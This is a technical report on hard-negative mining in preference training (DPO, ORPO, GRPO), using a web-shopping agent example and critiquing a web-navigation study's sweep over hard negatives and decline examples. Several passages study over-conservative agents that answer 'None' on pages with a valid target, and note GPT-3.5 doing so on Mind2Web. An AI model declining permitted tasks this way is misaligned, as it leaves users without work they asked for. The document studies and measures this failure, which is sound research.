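# Hard-Negative Mining in Preference Training and the Risk of an Over-Conservative Policy

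## Preference pairs, hard negatives and the two kinds of false negative

Preference training adjusts a machine-learning model by comparing answers. Each training item, called a preference pair, contains a situation, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer or action in a given situation. Developers of language models usually apply preference training after the model has learned to imitate good answers. They use it to make chatbots more helpful, improve translation and code, and train agents that operate websites.

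How much a policy learns from a preference pair depends heavily on the rejected answer. Suppose a user tells a web agent, a language model that reads a web page's code and outputs the element to click, to buy an iPhone 16. The page lists an iPhone 16, an iPhone 16 Pro, an iPhone 17, a refurbished iPhone 15 and a case for the iPhone 16, each with its own "Buy" button, and has a link to the privacy policy at the bottom. Hardly any agent would click the privacy link, but agents do make the mistake of clicking "Buy" under the iPhone 16 Pro. That mistake is a hard negative, which is a wrong answer that resembles the right one or that the current policy is likely to give.

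Training on hard negatives teaches an agent the distinctions that the task requires, but it can also make the agent so cautious about near misses that it declines to act or passes over an iPhone 16 that is on the page. A policy is over-conservative when declining or missing valid targets does more harm than the errors it avoids would have done.

### What imitation leaves out

In the imitation stage, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects situations $x$ with good answers $y$ and minimises

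$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or word fragment) of the answer. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to each token of the demonstrated answer. For the web agent, one training example contains the page, the instruction and the click on the iPhone 16's button.

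The formula has no term for the iPhone 16 Pro. Because probabilities sum to one, making the right click more probable must make something else less probable, but the loss is the same whichever element's probability falls. The two "Buy" buttons also share most of their features, including the label, the surrounding layout and nearly all of the product name, so an update that makes the agent more likely to click one can also make it more likely to click the other.

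*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) measured this effect by training OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection of dialogue pairs. During training, the probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The model had learned the general manner of such dialogue, which good and bad responses share. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models and datasets, but its cause is the form of the loss, which is the same for any model.

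Better demonstrations help only in part. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), human-written solutions to reasoning tasks may look quite unlike the model's own reasoning, and maximising their likelihood can then produce superficial imitation or memorisation. *Motif 3* (2026) uses more targeted demonstrations. It runs a preliminary model, looks for the decisions where failed attempts tend to go wrong, generates related cases and obtains corrected actions for them. This data supplies the right action where the mistake happens, but the loss still scores only the corrected action. If the agent keeps clicking the iPhone 16 Pro, more examples of clicking the iPhone 16 will help, but no term in the loss directly penalises the wrong click.

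### The DPO loss and its gradient weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adds that term. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

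Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually the product of the imitation stage. The fraction with $\pi_\theta$ shows how strongly the policy favours the preferred answer now, and the fraction with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shows how strongly it did at the start. The positive number $\beta$ scales the comparison, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

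The reward gap $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the change, from the reference model to the policy, in the log ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. A gap of zero means that the policy favours the preferred answer exactly as much as the reference model did, which may be a lot or not at all. A positive gap means that the policy favours it more than the reference model did.

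The formula comes from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the developer first trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons, then trains the policy to earn a high reward $r$ while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that equation for the reward and obtained

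$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. The standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons puts the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both answers belong to the same situation, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and only the policy and the reference model remain. DPO can therefore do without a separate reward model, and the drift penalty survives implicitly in the reference probabilities, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

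The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows what each pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ sets how strongly. The factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.007 at a gap of 5, some 75 times smaller, where the pair barely affects the policy. If the policy has moved the wrong way and the gap is negative, the factor rises above 0.5 towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

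DPO gives easy and hard negatives the same weight at the first step. The policy and the reference model are still identical, so every pair has a gap of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whether the negative is the privacy link or the iPhone 16 Pro. The privacy link has so little in common with the right button that a few updates are enough to separate them, which widens the gap and lowers the weight. The probability of the iPhone 16 Pro's button tends to rise and fall with the right button's, so the gap stays near 0 and the weight stays near 0.5 for much longer.

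When a training run is full of easy negatives, the loss can also fall and the average gap grow with little change in what the agent buys. Suppose the agent gives the iPhone 16 a probability of 0.5, the iPhone 16 Pro 0.3 and the privacy link 0.00001. With $\beta$ at 1 and the preferred answer's probability unchanged, making the privacy link a hundred times less probable widens that pair's gap by 4.6 and reduces its weight to about 0.01. The loss on that pair falls sharply, but the change frees less than one hundred-thousandth of the probability, which nobody using the agent would notice. Halving the probability of the iPhone 16 Pro widens its pair's gap by only 0.7, but it prevents fifteen wrong purchases in every hundred attempts.

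The value of $\beta$ affects how long a pair stays active. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 5 means that the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown about 148-fold since the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio must have grown by a factor of $e^{50}$, or roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$, to produce the same gap. With a low $\beta$, the policy can therefore move very far from the reference model before the weight fades, and two training runs with different values of $\beta$ can log the same gap for very different policies.

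### ORPO's odds-ratio loss

Hong and colleagues put imitation and comparison into one loss and dropped the reference model. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

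in the notation of *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that compares such losses. The quantity $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the answer's probability after an adjustment for length, $\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$ with $|y|$ the number of tokens, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ gives the odds of the answer.

The term $\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the imitation loss again. Here it acts as an anchor, which is an imitation loss added to preference training to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. The rest of the formula penalises the policy when the rejected answer's odds approach or exceed the preferred answer's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Hong and colleagues kept the penalty weak, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters.

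ORPO's gradient also contains a weight, equal to 1 divided by (1 + the odds ratio of preferred to rejected answer). This weight depends on the current odds and not on a starting point, so an easy negative has almost no effect from the first step. With the probabilities of the example, and treating each click as a single token, the weight is 0.30 for the iPhone 16 Pro and 0.00001 for the privacy link. The gradient also has a factor of $1/(1-p)$ for each answer, where $p$ is the answer's probability. This factor is close to 1 for an improbable answer and grows as the answer becomes more probable. Hong and colleagues incorrectly describe it as amplifying the gradient when an answer's probability is low.

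In the form given here, both losses compare one preferred answer with one rejected answer, although other losses take several at once.

### Where hard-negative mining came from

The search for hard negatives is decades older than either loss. It began in object detection, the task of finding objects such as faces in a photograph. A detector examines many image regions, and almost none of them contain a face. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports an imbalance of up to 100,000 background regions for every object in older systems and around 70 to 1 in newer ones. It traces the remedy to Sung and Poggio, who worked on face detection in the mid-1990s. They started with a small random set of background regions, trained the detector, ran it, added the background regions it mistook for faces to the training set, and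 trained it again. They called this bootstrapping; the name "hard negative mining" came later.

Shrivastava and colleagues adapted the procedure to neural networks, for which long pauses between rounds of mining would have made training too slow. At each training step, their method scored about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, removed near-duplicates, and trained on only 128 regions chosen for their high loss. On one of the two networks they tested, this raised mean average precision by 2.4 points over a hand-made rule for choosing difficult background regions.

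The same problem arose in metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar things close together. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trained a network on triplets, each containing two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. The loss required the stranger's photograph to lie farther from the first photograph than the matching one did, by a fixed margin. Triplets that already met this requirement contributed nothing, so choosing triplets at random wasted most of the computation. But choosing the hardest strangers early in training could make the network collapse and map every face to the same point. Schroff and colleagues also warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the selection if the whole training set were searched. They settled on "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away than the matching photograph but still within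 the margin.

Researchers in text retrieval took up the idea around 2020. A retrieval model learns to rank passages by their relevance to a query, and a hard negative is an irrelevant passage that closely resembles a relevant one in meaning. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) recounts how Karpukhin and colleagues took their hard negatives from the top results of BM25, a keyword-based search method. This required only one search for the whole of training, but it favoured passages with the same words as the query. A method called ANCE, from *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), instead used the retrieval model to search the entire collection during training and took the irrelevant passages it ranked highly as negatives. The argument was that negatives from a narrow local selection produced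 small gradients and contributed little to learning, while negatives from the whole collection produced much larger gradients.

*SimANS* (2022) shows why easy negatives contribute little to training. In the usual retrieval loss, each negative's gradient is multiplied by its relevance score, rescaled so that the scores of the positive and all the negatives sum to one. This factor is near zero for a passage that the model already scores far below the positive. DPO and ORPO weight their pairs by different quantities, but in both, a negative contributes almost nothing once the model strongly favors the preferred response over it.

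### Candidates drawn, negatives kept, decline examples added

Anyone who builds such training data has three numbers to choose. Papers often give them similar names, or the same letter.

| Setting | What it counts | In the iPhone example |
|---|---|---|
| $n$, size of the candidate pool | All answers that the developer draws or lists before choosing any as a negative | The 60 clickable elements on the page, or 5 answers sampled from the policy |
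| $k$, size of the hard-negative set | The negatives that the developer keeps and trains on for one preferred answer | 3: the buttons for the iPhone 16 Pro, the iPhone 17 and the case |
| $g$, decline examples per original example | Added training examples with no valid target, where the right output is to decline | 2 copies of the page with requests for phones that it does not list, each with the answer "None" |

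If the developer ranks the pool by resemblance to the right answer and keeps the top $k$ negatives, increasing $n$ makes the negatives harder, while increasing $k$ makes them easier on average. With $k$ fixed at 3, a larger pool offers more chances of a close resemblance. With $n$ fixed at 60, a larger $k$ reaches further down the list. At $k = 59$, the training set includes every element except the right one, so the developer has not selected anything. The number $g$ determines how often training rewards the agent for doing nothing, and it can change while $n$ and $k$ stay fixed.

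The work of Shrivastava and colleagues is an early example of this distinction, with 4,000 regions as $n$ and the 128 kept as $k$ in each training step. *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning*, a review by Xu, Lian and colleagues (2022), describes a general procedure that draws a set of candidates, scores them all and only then selects $K$ negatives. Lafarge and Koelzer (2023), in *Fine-Grained Hard Negative Mining*, searched for the best number to keep. They trained a detector of dividing cells in tissue images, ranked the negative examples by an earlier model's confidence and tried different cutoffs. The best cutoff kept 121,738 negatives, and they credit the search with raising average precision on their validation images from 0.760 to 0.826.

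The labels a paper gives its quantities are less reliable than its description of the procedure. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a web-navigation study, uses $K$ for a "pool size" that is actually the number of negatives kept. It also uses $G$ for both the volume of decline examples and the number of answers sampled per situation in a later training stage. A reader who copied "a pool of 20" from such a paper and then kept one negative out of 20 would be running a different experiment. It is safer to find the step where the procedure discards candidates and count how many go in and how many come out.

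### Two senses of "rejection" and of "false negative"

"Rejection" has two meanings in this field. A rejected answer is the member of a preference pair whose probability training pushes down relative to the other. Peng and colleagues use "rejection" to mean that the agent finds no valid target and answers "None". That "None" can be either the preferred or the rejected answer in a pair. When the user asks for an iPhone 14 and the page has none, "None" is preferred and clicking the refurbished iPhone 15 is rejected. When the user asks for an iPhone 16 that is on the page and in stock, a developer may well make "None" the rejected answer, to discourage needless refusals. A dataset with "more rejection samples" could therefore have more wrong clicks to avoid or more occasions to decline, which would probably change the agent in different ways. Calling the output "declining" removes the ambiguity.

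"False negative" is a more confusing term, because both of its meanings describe things that go wrong when hard-negative training goes too far. In retrieval and the rest of contrastive learning, a false negative is an error in the training data. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, define it as a relevant passage labelled "irrelevant". Such errors arise mostly because nobody has judged every passage. *ARHN* (2026) attributes them to incomplete annotation and to bias in which passages reach the annotators. Training on them penalizes the model for correct predictions, according to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026). A plainer name is "mislabelled negative", meaning an acceptable answer that the developer trained the model to treat as wrong.

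The shopping page can easily produce a false negative. Suppose the shop shows the same iPhone 16 twice, once in the main list and once as a sponsored item at the top, and the person recording the demonstration clicked the one in the list. A mining procedure that looks for the closest match to the right button will choose the sponsored one as the hardest negative, since it is the same product at the same price. The DPO weight does not prevent this pair from influencing training for a long time, because the weight depends only on the reward gap, which grows slowly for two nearly identical buttons. SimANS reports the same tendency in retrieval, where negatives taken from the top of the ranking are more likely to be false because they resemble the right passages.

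In classification, a false negative is an error in behaviour in which the system fails to report something that is there. For an agent, this is a missed target, where a right answer existed and the policy declined or passed over it. For example, the user asks for an iPhone 16, the page has one in stock, and the agent answers "None".

A mislabelled negative can cause missed targets. An agent repeatedly trained to avoid the sponsored iPhone 16 may later decline to act on a page where the sponsored listing is the only iPhone 16. Missed targets can also occur when every label is correct, for example if the training data contain so many decline examples that the agent habitually answers "None" on crowded pages. Checking the labels of the hardest negatives will find the mislabelled sponsored listing but not an excess of decline examples. To detect that problem, the developer has to test the agent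 on pages with a valid target and count how often it fails to act.

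## A web-navigation experiment that varied both settings

Peng and colleagues trained versions of a web agent that differed in $k$, the number of hard negatives kept for each right answer, and in $g$, the number of decline examples. They report that 20 hard negatives worked better than 1 or 50, and that 10 decline examples worked better than 50, which they say made the policy "overly conservative". Few claims about the risk of over-caution are as direct, and this one comes from a system with 32 billion parameters. But the paper is unclear about exactly what they varied, and they did not measure how often the agent declined.

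They tested the agent on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on 137 real websites. People demonstrated each task in a browser, and the collection stores every page with the element they used. At each step, the agent receives the task, the current page and the correct history of earlier actions, and must name the next element and operation. *Mind2Web* (2023), the paper that presented the collection, counts a step as successful only if both are right. The tests cover new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar fields such as travel or shopping, and websites in new fields.

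### The mined negatives and the decline examples

To find hard negatives, Peng and colleagues compared every interactive element $e$ on a page with the right one, $e^+$, using the score

$$S(e, e^+) = 0.6\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(e,e^+)}{\max(|e|,|e^+|)}\right) + 0.4\,\frac{|A(e)\cap A(e^+)|}{|A(e)\cup A(e^+)|}$$

A web page's code forms a tree in which elements contain other elements. TED, the tree edit distance, measures how much one element and its contents must change to match the other, and $|e|$ is the number of nodes in the element. $A(e)$ is the set of the element's attributes, such as class names, labels and words of text, so the second fraction is the share of attributes that the two elements have in common. The candidate pool $n$ was every interactive element on the page except the right one, and the 20 highest-scoring elements became the hard negatives ($k = 20$).

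In the iPhone example, the "Buy" buttons for the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro have the same internal structure, which gives the full 0.6. If they share four of five distinct attributes, the total is 0.92. The privacy link has a different tag and no attributes in common with the correct button, so it scores 0.

The score is much weaker at ranking one button against another, because it compares only the elements and their contents. Peng and colleagues give the example of a flight list in which every entry has an identical "Select" button with the airline's name beside it. If the user wants the 10:00 United flight, every other "Select" button in the list gets a perfect score, including Delta's. On a page with 40 flights, the sorting order of equal scores would decide which 20 became negatives, so a 10:05 United flight would be no more likely to be chosen than an evening Delta flight.

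The mining algorithm also excludes only the exact target from the negatives. Mind2Web's test sometimes accepts any of several elements, so an element that the test counts as right can enter training as a negative. Peng and colleagues accepted small differences when they checked their synthetic data, such as a button versus the text element inside it, but the mining algorithm does not. Actions on another valid route through the website can also become negatives, because Mind2Web records only one route per task. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) addressed this limitation by adding alternative valid actions.

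For the decline examples, Peng and colleagues changed the instruction so that the page no longer had a valid target, which made "None" the correct output. They either swapped the named item, turning "Buy iPhone 16" into "Buy iPhone 17" on a page with only the iPhone 16, or asked for an impossible action, such as clicking "Register" on a page with only a "Login" button.

An appendix describes a variant in which the researchers disabled a valid button, such as "Add to Cart", and set the label to "None", so that the agent would learn to stop when it saw the HTML attribute `disabled`. But according to the same appendix, they removed all but seven kinds of attribute from each page's code, and `disabled` is not one of the seven. If the cleaning worked as described and the page had no text such as "Sold Out", the agent received the original page and request with the label changed to "None", which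 would teach it to decline when a valid target is present.

Swapping the named item could cause a similar problem. Mind2Web's instructions describe whole tasks, and an agent often has to pass through several pages before it can tell whether an item exists. If a user asks for a phone that the shop does not sell, the right first step on the home page is still to search for it, so "None" would be the wrong label. Peng and colleagues print one sample input with an instruction for a single step, so they may have rewritten the tasks, but they do not describe doing so. They checked 200 synthetic examples by hand, and 96% passed. They report no comparable check of the mined negatives or the decline examples.

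The full dataset of 590,000 examples, called Triton, combines these 290,000 synthetic examples with 300,000 based on Mind2Web. To make the synthetic examples, one language model wrote an instruction for an element on an artificial web page, and a second model had to find the element from the instruction and the page's code. The researchers kept only the examples on which the two models agreed.

### Results after each training stage

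Peng and colleagues first trained the model by imitation on all 590,000 examples. For the ORPO stage, they sampled five outputs per instruction from this model and used the most probable wrong one as the rejected answer. The preferred answer was always the recorded action.

The final stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same situation, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers applied it to 80,000 complex examples, sampling five answers for each. An answer received 0.1 for a valid format. If it also chose the right element, it received another 1, up to 1 for the accuracy of the action, and a bonus of 1 for a perfect match. The reward therefore discouraged declining on pages with a valid target, because "None" could score at most 0.1, the same as a wrong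 click, while a guess had some chance of the full 3.1.

| Step success on Mind2Web | Overall | New tasks | New websites | New fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 47.6% | 53.1% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| After ORPO | 53.2% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| After GRPO | 58.7% | 60.2% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

Before this training, the model's overall step success was 14.6%. ORPO added 5.6 points to the result of imitation, and GRPO added another 5.5. But GRPO's overall figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. The three test splits average 56.8%, or 57.6% when weighted by number of steps, and either average would make GRPO's gain about 4 points. The untrained model is also listed with 27.9% step success on new websites but only 23.1% element accuracy. One of these must be wrong, because a successful step requires the right element. Mistakes of this size would matter in a comparison of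 settings that differ by only a few points.

Peng and colleagues also trained the model by imitation on different parts of the data. It scored 36.3% when trained on the original Mind2Web steps alone and 42.0% when trained on a version expanded with hard negatives and decline examples. They credit the 5.7-point gain to hard-negative mining, but no run used hard negatives without decline examples, or the reverse, so either could have caused it. Longer training could also explain the gain. The expanded version was roughly 40 times as large, so if each run made the same number of passes over its data, the second model had about 40 times as many updates.

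### What the sweep changed

Peng and colleagues present the sweep as a plot of step success against the two settings. In the text, they mention values of 1, 20 and 50 for $k$ and 10 and 50 for $g$, but give no success rates. They describe an inverted U for $k$ and attribute the fall at 50 to "noise". Results at 1, 20 and 50 alone could fit a peak at 10 or 35 as well as one at 20.

Both settings belong to the imitation stage, where they determine what goes into the 590,000 examples. Each ORPO pair had one rejected answer, taken from the model's own outputs, whatever the value of $k$. However, $k$ and $g$ could still affect ORPO indirectly, because a different imitation-trained model would make different mistakes. The paper does not specify whether the plotted success rates come from the model after imitation or after all three stages. In either case, the sweep gives no direct evidence on how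 many rejected answers to use in preference training.

It is also unclear how the mined negatives influenced the model, since the imitation loss has no term for a wrong answer. The dataset contains 140,000 hard-negative examples for about 7,000 original steps, or 20 per step, so each negative probably produced one training example. That example might have been a multiple-choice question with both the target and the negative among the options, which would train the agent to tell them apart. It might have been the same page with the same right answer, in which case a larger $k$ only added repetition. Or it might have been a list of options without the target, where the right output was "None". In that case, raising $k$ also raised the number of decline examples, so the sweep did not vary the two settings independently.

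The number of decline examples is also puzzling. The dataset has 153,000, or about 22 per original step if there were 7,000 steps, but Peng and colleagues say they chose 10. Their "7k trajectories" must be single steps, because OSU NLP Group's *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, a version of the benchmark with screenshots, lists 7,775 training actions from 1,009 tasks. That makes just under 20 decline examples per step, which would fit 10 for each of the two ways of changing the instruction. The paper also describes the dataset as about 40 times its original size, which fits 20 hard negatives and 20 decline examples per step.

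That seems the likeliest explanation, but it is not certain. The figure of 153,000 is also exactly what remains after subtracting 7,000 and 140,000 from a round total of 300,000, so it may not come from a count. The two readings imply very different training data:

| Meaning of $g$ | Decline examples at 10 | Decline examples at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Per original step | 70,000 (32%) | 350,000 (70%) |
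| Per original step, for each way of changing the instruction | 140,000 (49%) | 700,000 (83%) |

The percentages are shares of the Mind2Web-based examples. They assume 7,000 original steps, $k = 20$ and a valid target in every hard-negative example. Including the synthetic examples lowers the shares at 50 to 44% and 62%. A developer who read the recommended 10 as 10 per step would train on fewer than half as many decline examples as Triton contains.

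The amount of data probably also changed, because Peng and colleagues do not mention holding it constant. Raising $k$ from 20 to 50 would add 210,000 examples drawn from the same 7,000 pages, and raising $g$ from 10 to 50 would add at least 280,000. The poorer results at 50 could therefore come from overtraining on near-copies of a small set of pages.

### Whether the agent declined too often

Peng and colleagues say that 50 decline examples caused "false negatives", by which they evidently mean missed targets. Their measurements cannot show this, because a needless "None" and a wrong click both count as failures. Suppose an agent gets 48 steps in 100 right, clicks the wrong element on 46 and declines on 6. After training with more decline examples, its step success falls to 44%. The agent may have become more cautious, now declining on 22 steps and clicking wrongly on 34, or it may have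 become less accurate for some other reason, still declining on 6 but clicking wrongly on 50.

Operation F1, one of the published measures, gives weak evidence that the Triton model declined often. It compares the agent's operation, including any typed text, with the recorded one. *Ponder & Press* (2024) found that answering "Click" at every step scores over 80% on the screenshot version of Mind2Web, because most steps are clicks. After imitation, the Triton model scored only 67% to 75%, so it seems to have output something else, possibly "None", at many steps where a click was right. However, the fine-tuned models in *Mind2Web* scored 65% to 77% without Triton's decline examples, so the low score may have more to do with how the test works.

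It is unclear whether the test offered "None" as an option. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes two ways of running Mind2Web. In one, the agent names the element directly from the page's code. In the other, a smaller model narrows the page to 50 candidates, and the agent chooses among them in groups of five, each with a "None" option. The selected elements go into new groups until one is left or the agent has answered "None" to every group. If only one of the 50 candidates is right, nine of the first ten groups contain no valid target, so the agent needs to answer "None" many times to find the right element. Decline examples could improve its performance in this format without making it better at judging a whole page. Peng and colleagues say only that they followed standard protocols. Their reward formula refers to an "Option C", which suggests multiple choice, but their sample input shows a page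 with numbered elements.

Every step has a recorded target, so answering "None" for the page as a whole always fails the step. This is true even when the smaller ranking model leaves the target out of its 50 candidates, as it did on 11% to 15% of steps in the original tests. The sweep therefore measured the harm decline examples do when a target exists, but did not measure the wrong purchases they might prevent when there is none. The best $g$ could be higher than 10 for users who sometimes ask for unavailable items.

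On this benchmark, GPT-3.5, given three worked examples and no further training, chose the right element only about 20% of the time. *Mind2Web* reports that it tended to answer "None" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. A similar analysis of the Triton model at $g = 10$ and $g = 50$ would have tested the claim of over-caution directly. Needless "None" answers would also do more harm in real use than step success suggests. The test supplies the correct history at every step, so a needless "None" fails only that step, while on a live website it could end the task.

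According to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their paper, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not repeat their training with different random seeds and report no error bars, because of the computing required. The three test splits contain 6,418 steps, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points at 50% success if the steps are independent. The true margin is wider because steps from the same task are related, and this estimate also leaves out variation between training runs. The gains from ORPO and GRPO are well above 1.2 points, but without numbers for the sweep, readers cannot tell whether its differences are too.

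The choice of 20 and 10 may also have depended on the test data. Peng and colleagues say they ran their comparison of training components on a "development set", data for choosing settings before the final test. Yet the comparison's results for the three trained models match their main test results exactly, and OSU NLP Group lists only a training split and three test splits. If they chose $k$ and $g$ on the same data, part of the advantage of those values could be luck on those test steps.

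## Finding hard negatives and deciding how many candidates to draw

Throughout their sweep, Peng and colleagues ranked the elements on the page by their resemblance to the right one and used the top of the list as hard negatives. Other developers choose negatives using the policy's own probabilities, a reward model's scores, or a statistical test, or draw them from a second agent's failures. Drawing more candidates makes the negatives harder under some of these methods and easier under others.

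| Rule for choosing the rejected answer | Effect of a larger pool |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the right answer | Harder negatives, down to near-copies of the right answer |
| Most probable wrong answer under the current policy | Harder negatives, until the pool contains the policy's commonest mistake |
| Lowest reward among samples | Easier and odder negatives |
| Failure of a second agent | Little, since the hardness comes from how the developer trains that agent |
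| Nearest answer that is statistically worse | Harder negatives, with more chances that a "worse" answer is just as good |

### The most similar candidate

To rank candidates by similarity to the right answer, a developer needs only a way to measure that similarity, such as Triton's comparison of page code. Adding candidates can only bring the best match closer to the right answer.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren et al., 2026) provides a way to estimate how fast this happens. It fits a curve to the highest similarity scores that a trained encoder, a network that represents each item as a list of numbers, gave to unrelated items. The fitted curve has an upper limit and a shape parameter of −0.39. The gap between the best match and that limit therefore shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.39}$, where $n$ is the pool size, so making the pool ten times as large reduces the gap to about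 41% of its previous size. Page elements or chat responses would have a different exponent, but in a large enough pool the hardest negative is nearly a copy of the right answer and may itself be correct.

Similarity also doesn't measure which mistakes the policy makes. An iPhone 16 case shares most of its name with the phone, but if the agent never clicks the case when asked to buy the phone, training on that pair prevents no wrong purchases.

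### The policy's most likely mistake

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) drew their negatives from the policy. They started with expert trajectories, which are recorded sequences of correct actions. At each recorded step, they sampled four actions from the current policy without executing them. They discarded actions that a program could not parse and those equivalent to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. From the rest, they kept the action with the highest probability under the policy and paired it with the expert's action for DPO. If nothing was left, they skipped the step. Their $K$ is the number of actions sampled ($n$ in this report), while the number kept is always one. Peng and colleagues followed a similar rule in their ORPO stage, with five samples.

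The iPhone example shows why a small pool can be enough. Suppose again that the agent gives the iPhone 16 a probability of 0.5 and the iPhone 16 Pro 0.3, and divides the remaining 0.2 among less likely elements.

| Actions sampled | Chance of at least one wrong action | Chance that the iPhone 16 Pro is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 51% |
| 4 | 94% | 76% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 94% |

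Once the iPhone 16 Pro is in the pool, further samples change nothing, since no other wrong action is more probable. Chen and Yuille found a similar pattern with a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a test of tool use. Accuracy rose when they increased the number of samples from one to between two and four, then levelled off. They conclude that one plausible mistake per step provides most of the benefit. Part of the improvement may also come from having more steps to train on, since the developer in the iPhone example would have to skip half of the steps with a single sample.

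Before preference training, Chen and Yuille trained their models by imitation on several versions of each decision. Some versions changed the tool names or the call format, and others added an earlier mistake and its correction to the history. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, then had a success rate of 23.8% on τ-bench retail, a customer service simulation, and 52.4% on Mind2Web. Preference training raised these rates to 41.4% and 64.4%, averaged over three runs. The Mind2Web result is higher than Triton's 58.7%, but Chen and Yuille's agent chose among lettered options, so the two may not be comparable.

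The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results on StableToolBench, using the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B and the somewhat larger Gemma3-4B. The table gives accuracy on the standard tasks and on tasks altered by changes such as renaming the tools or adding irrelevant text.

| Training | Qwen, standard | Qwen, altered | Gemma, standard | Gemma, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
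| Imitation, one version of each decision | 57.1% | 52.3% | 65.4% | 50.1% |
| Imitation, several versions | 83.4% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Without the first imitation stage | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the anchor | 72.5% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| Without new names and formats | 88.5% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 61.2% |
| Without histories containing a mistake | 89.2% | 78.5% | 76.1% | 65.3% |
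| Without either kind of variation | 88.0% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 64.0% |

Without the first imitation stage, the models produced nothing that the test could parse. Without the anchor, both models scored about 10 points below the version trained by imitation alone on several variations of each decision, so hard negatives without an anchor did more harm than good. Lowering the probability of a wrong action can also lower the probability of the right one. The variations of each decision mattered mainly for the altered tasks.

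The table does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing the hardest mistake, because it includes no run that uses a random wrong action instead of the most probable one. The run with one sample per step is the closest, since its negative is a random draw from the policy's mistakes, but it also skipped more steps. The table also has no run that continues imitation alone through the preference stage. Chen and Yuille calculate that the preference term starts out an order of magnitude weaker than the anchor, so some of the improvement could come from additional imitation.

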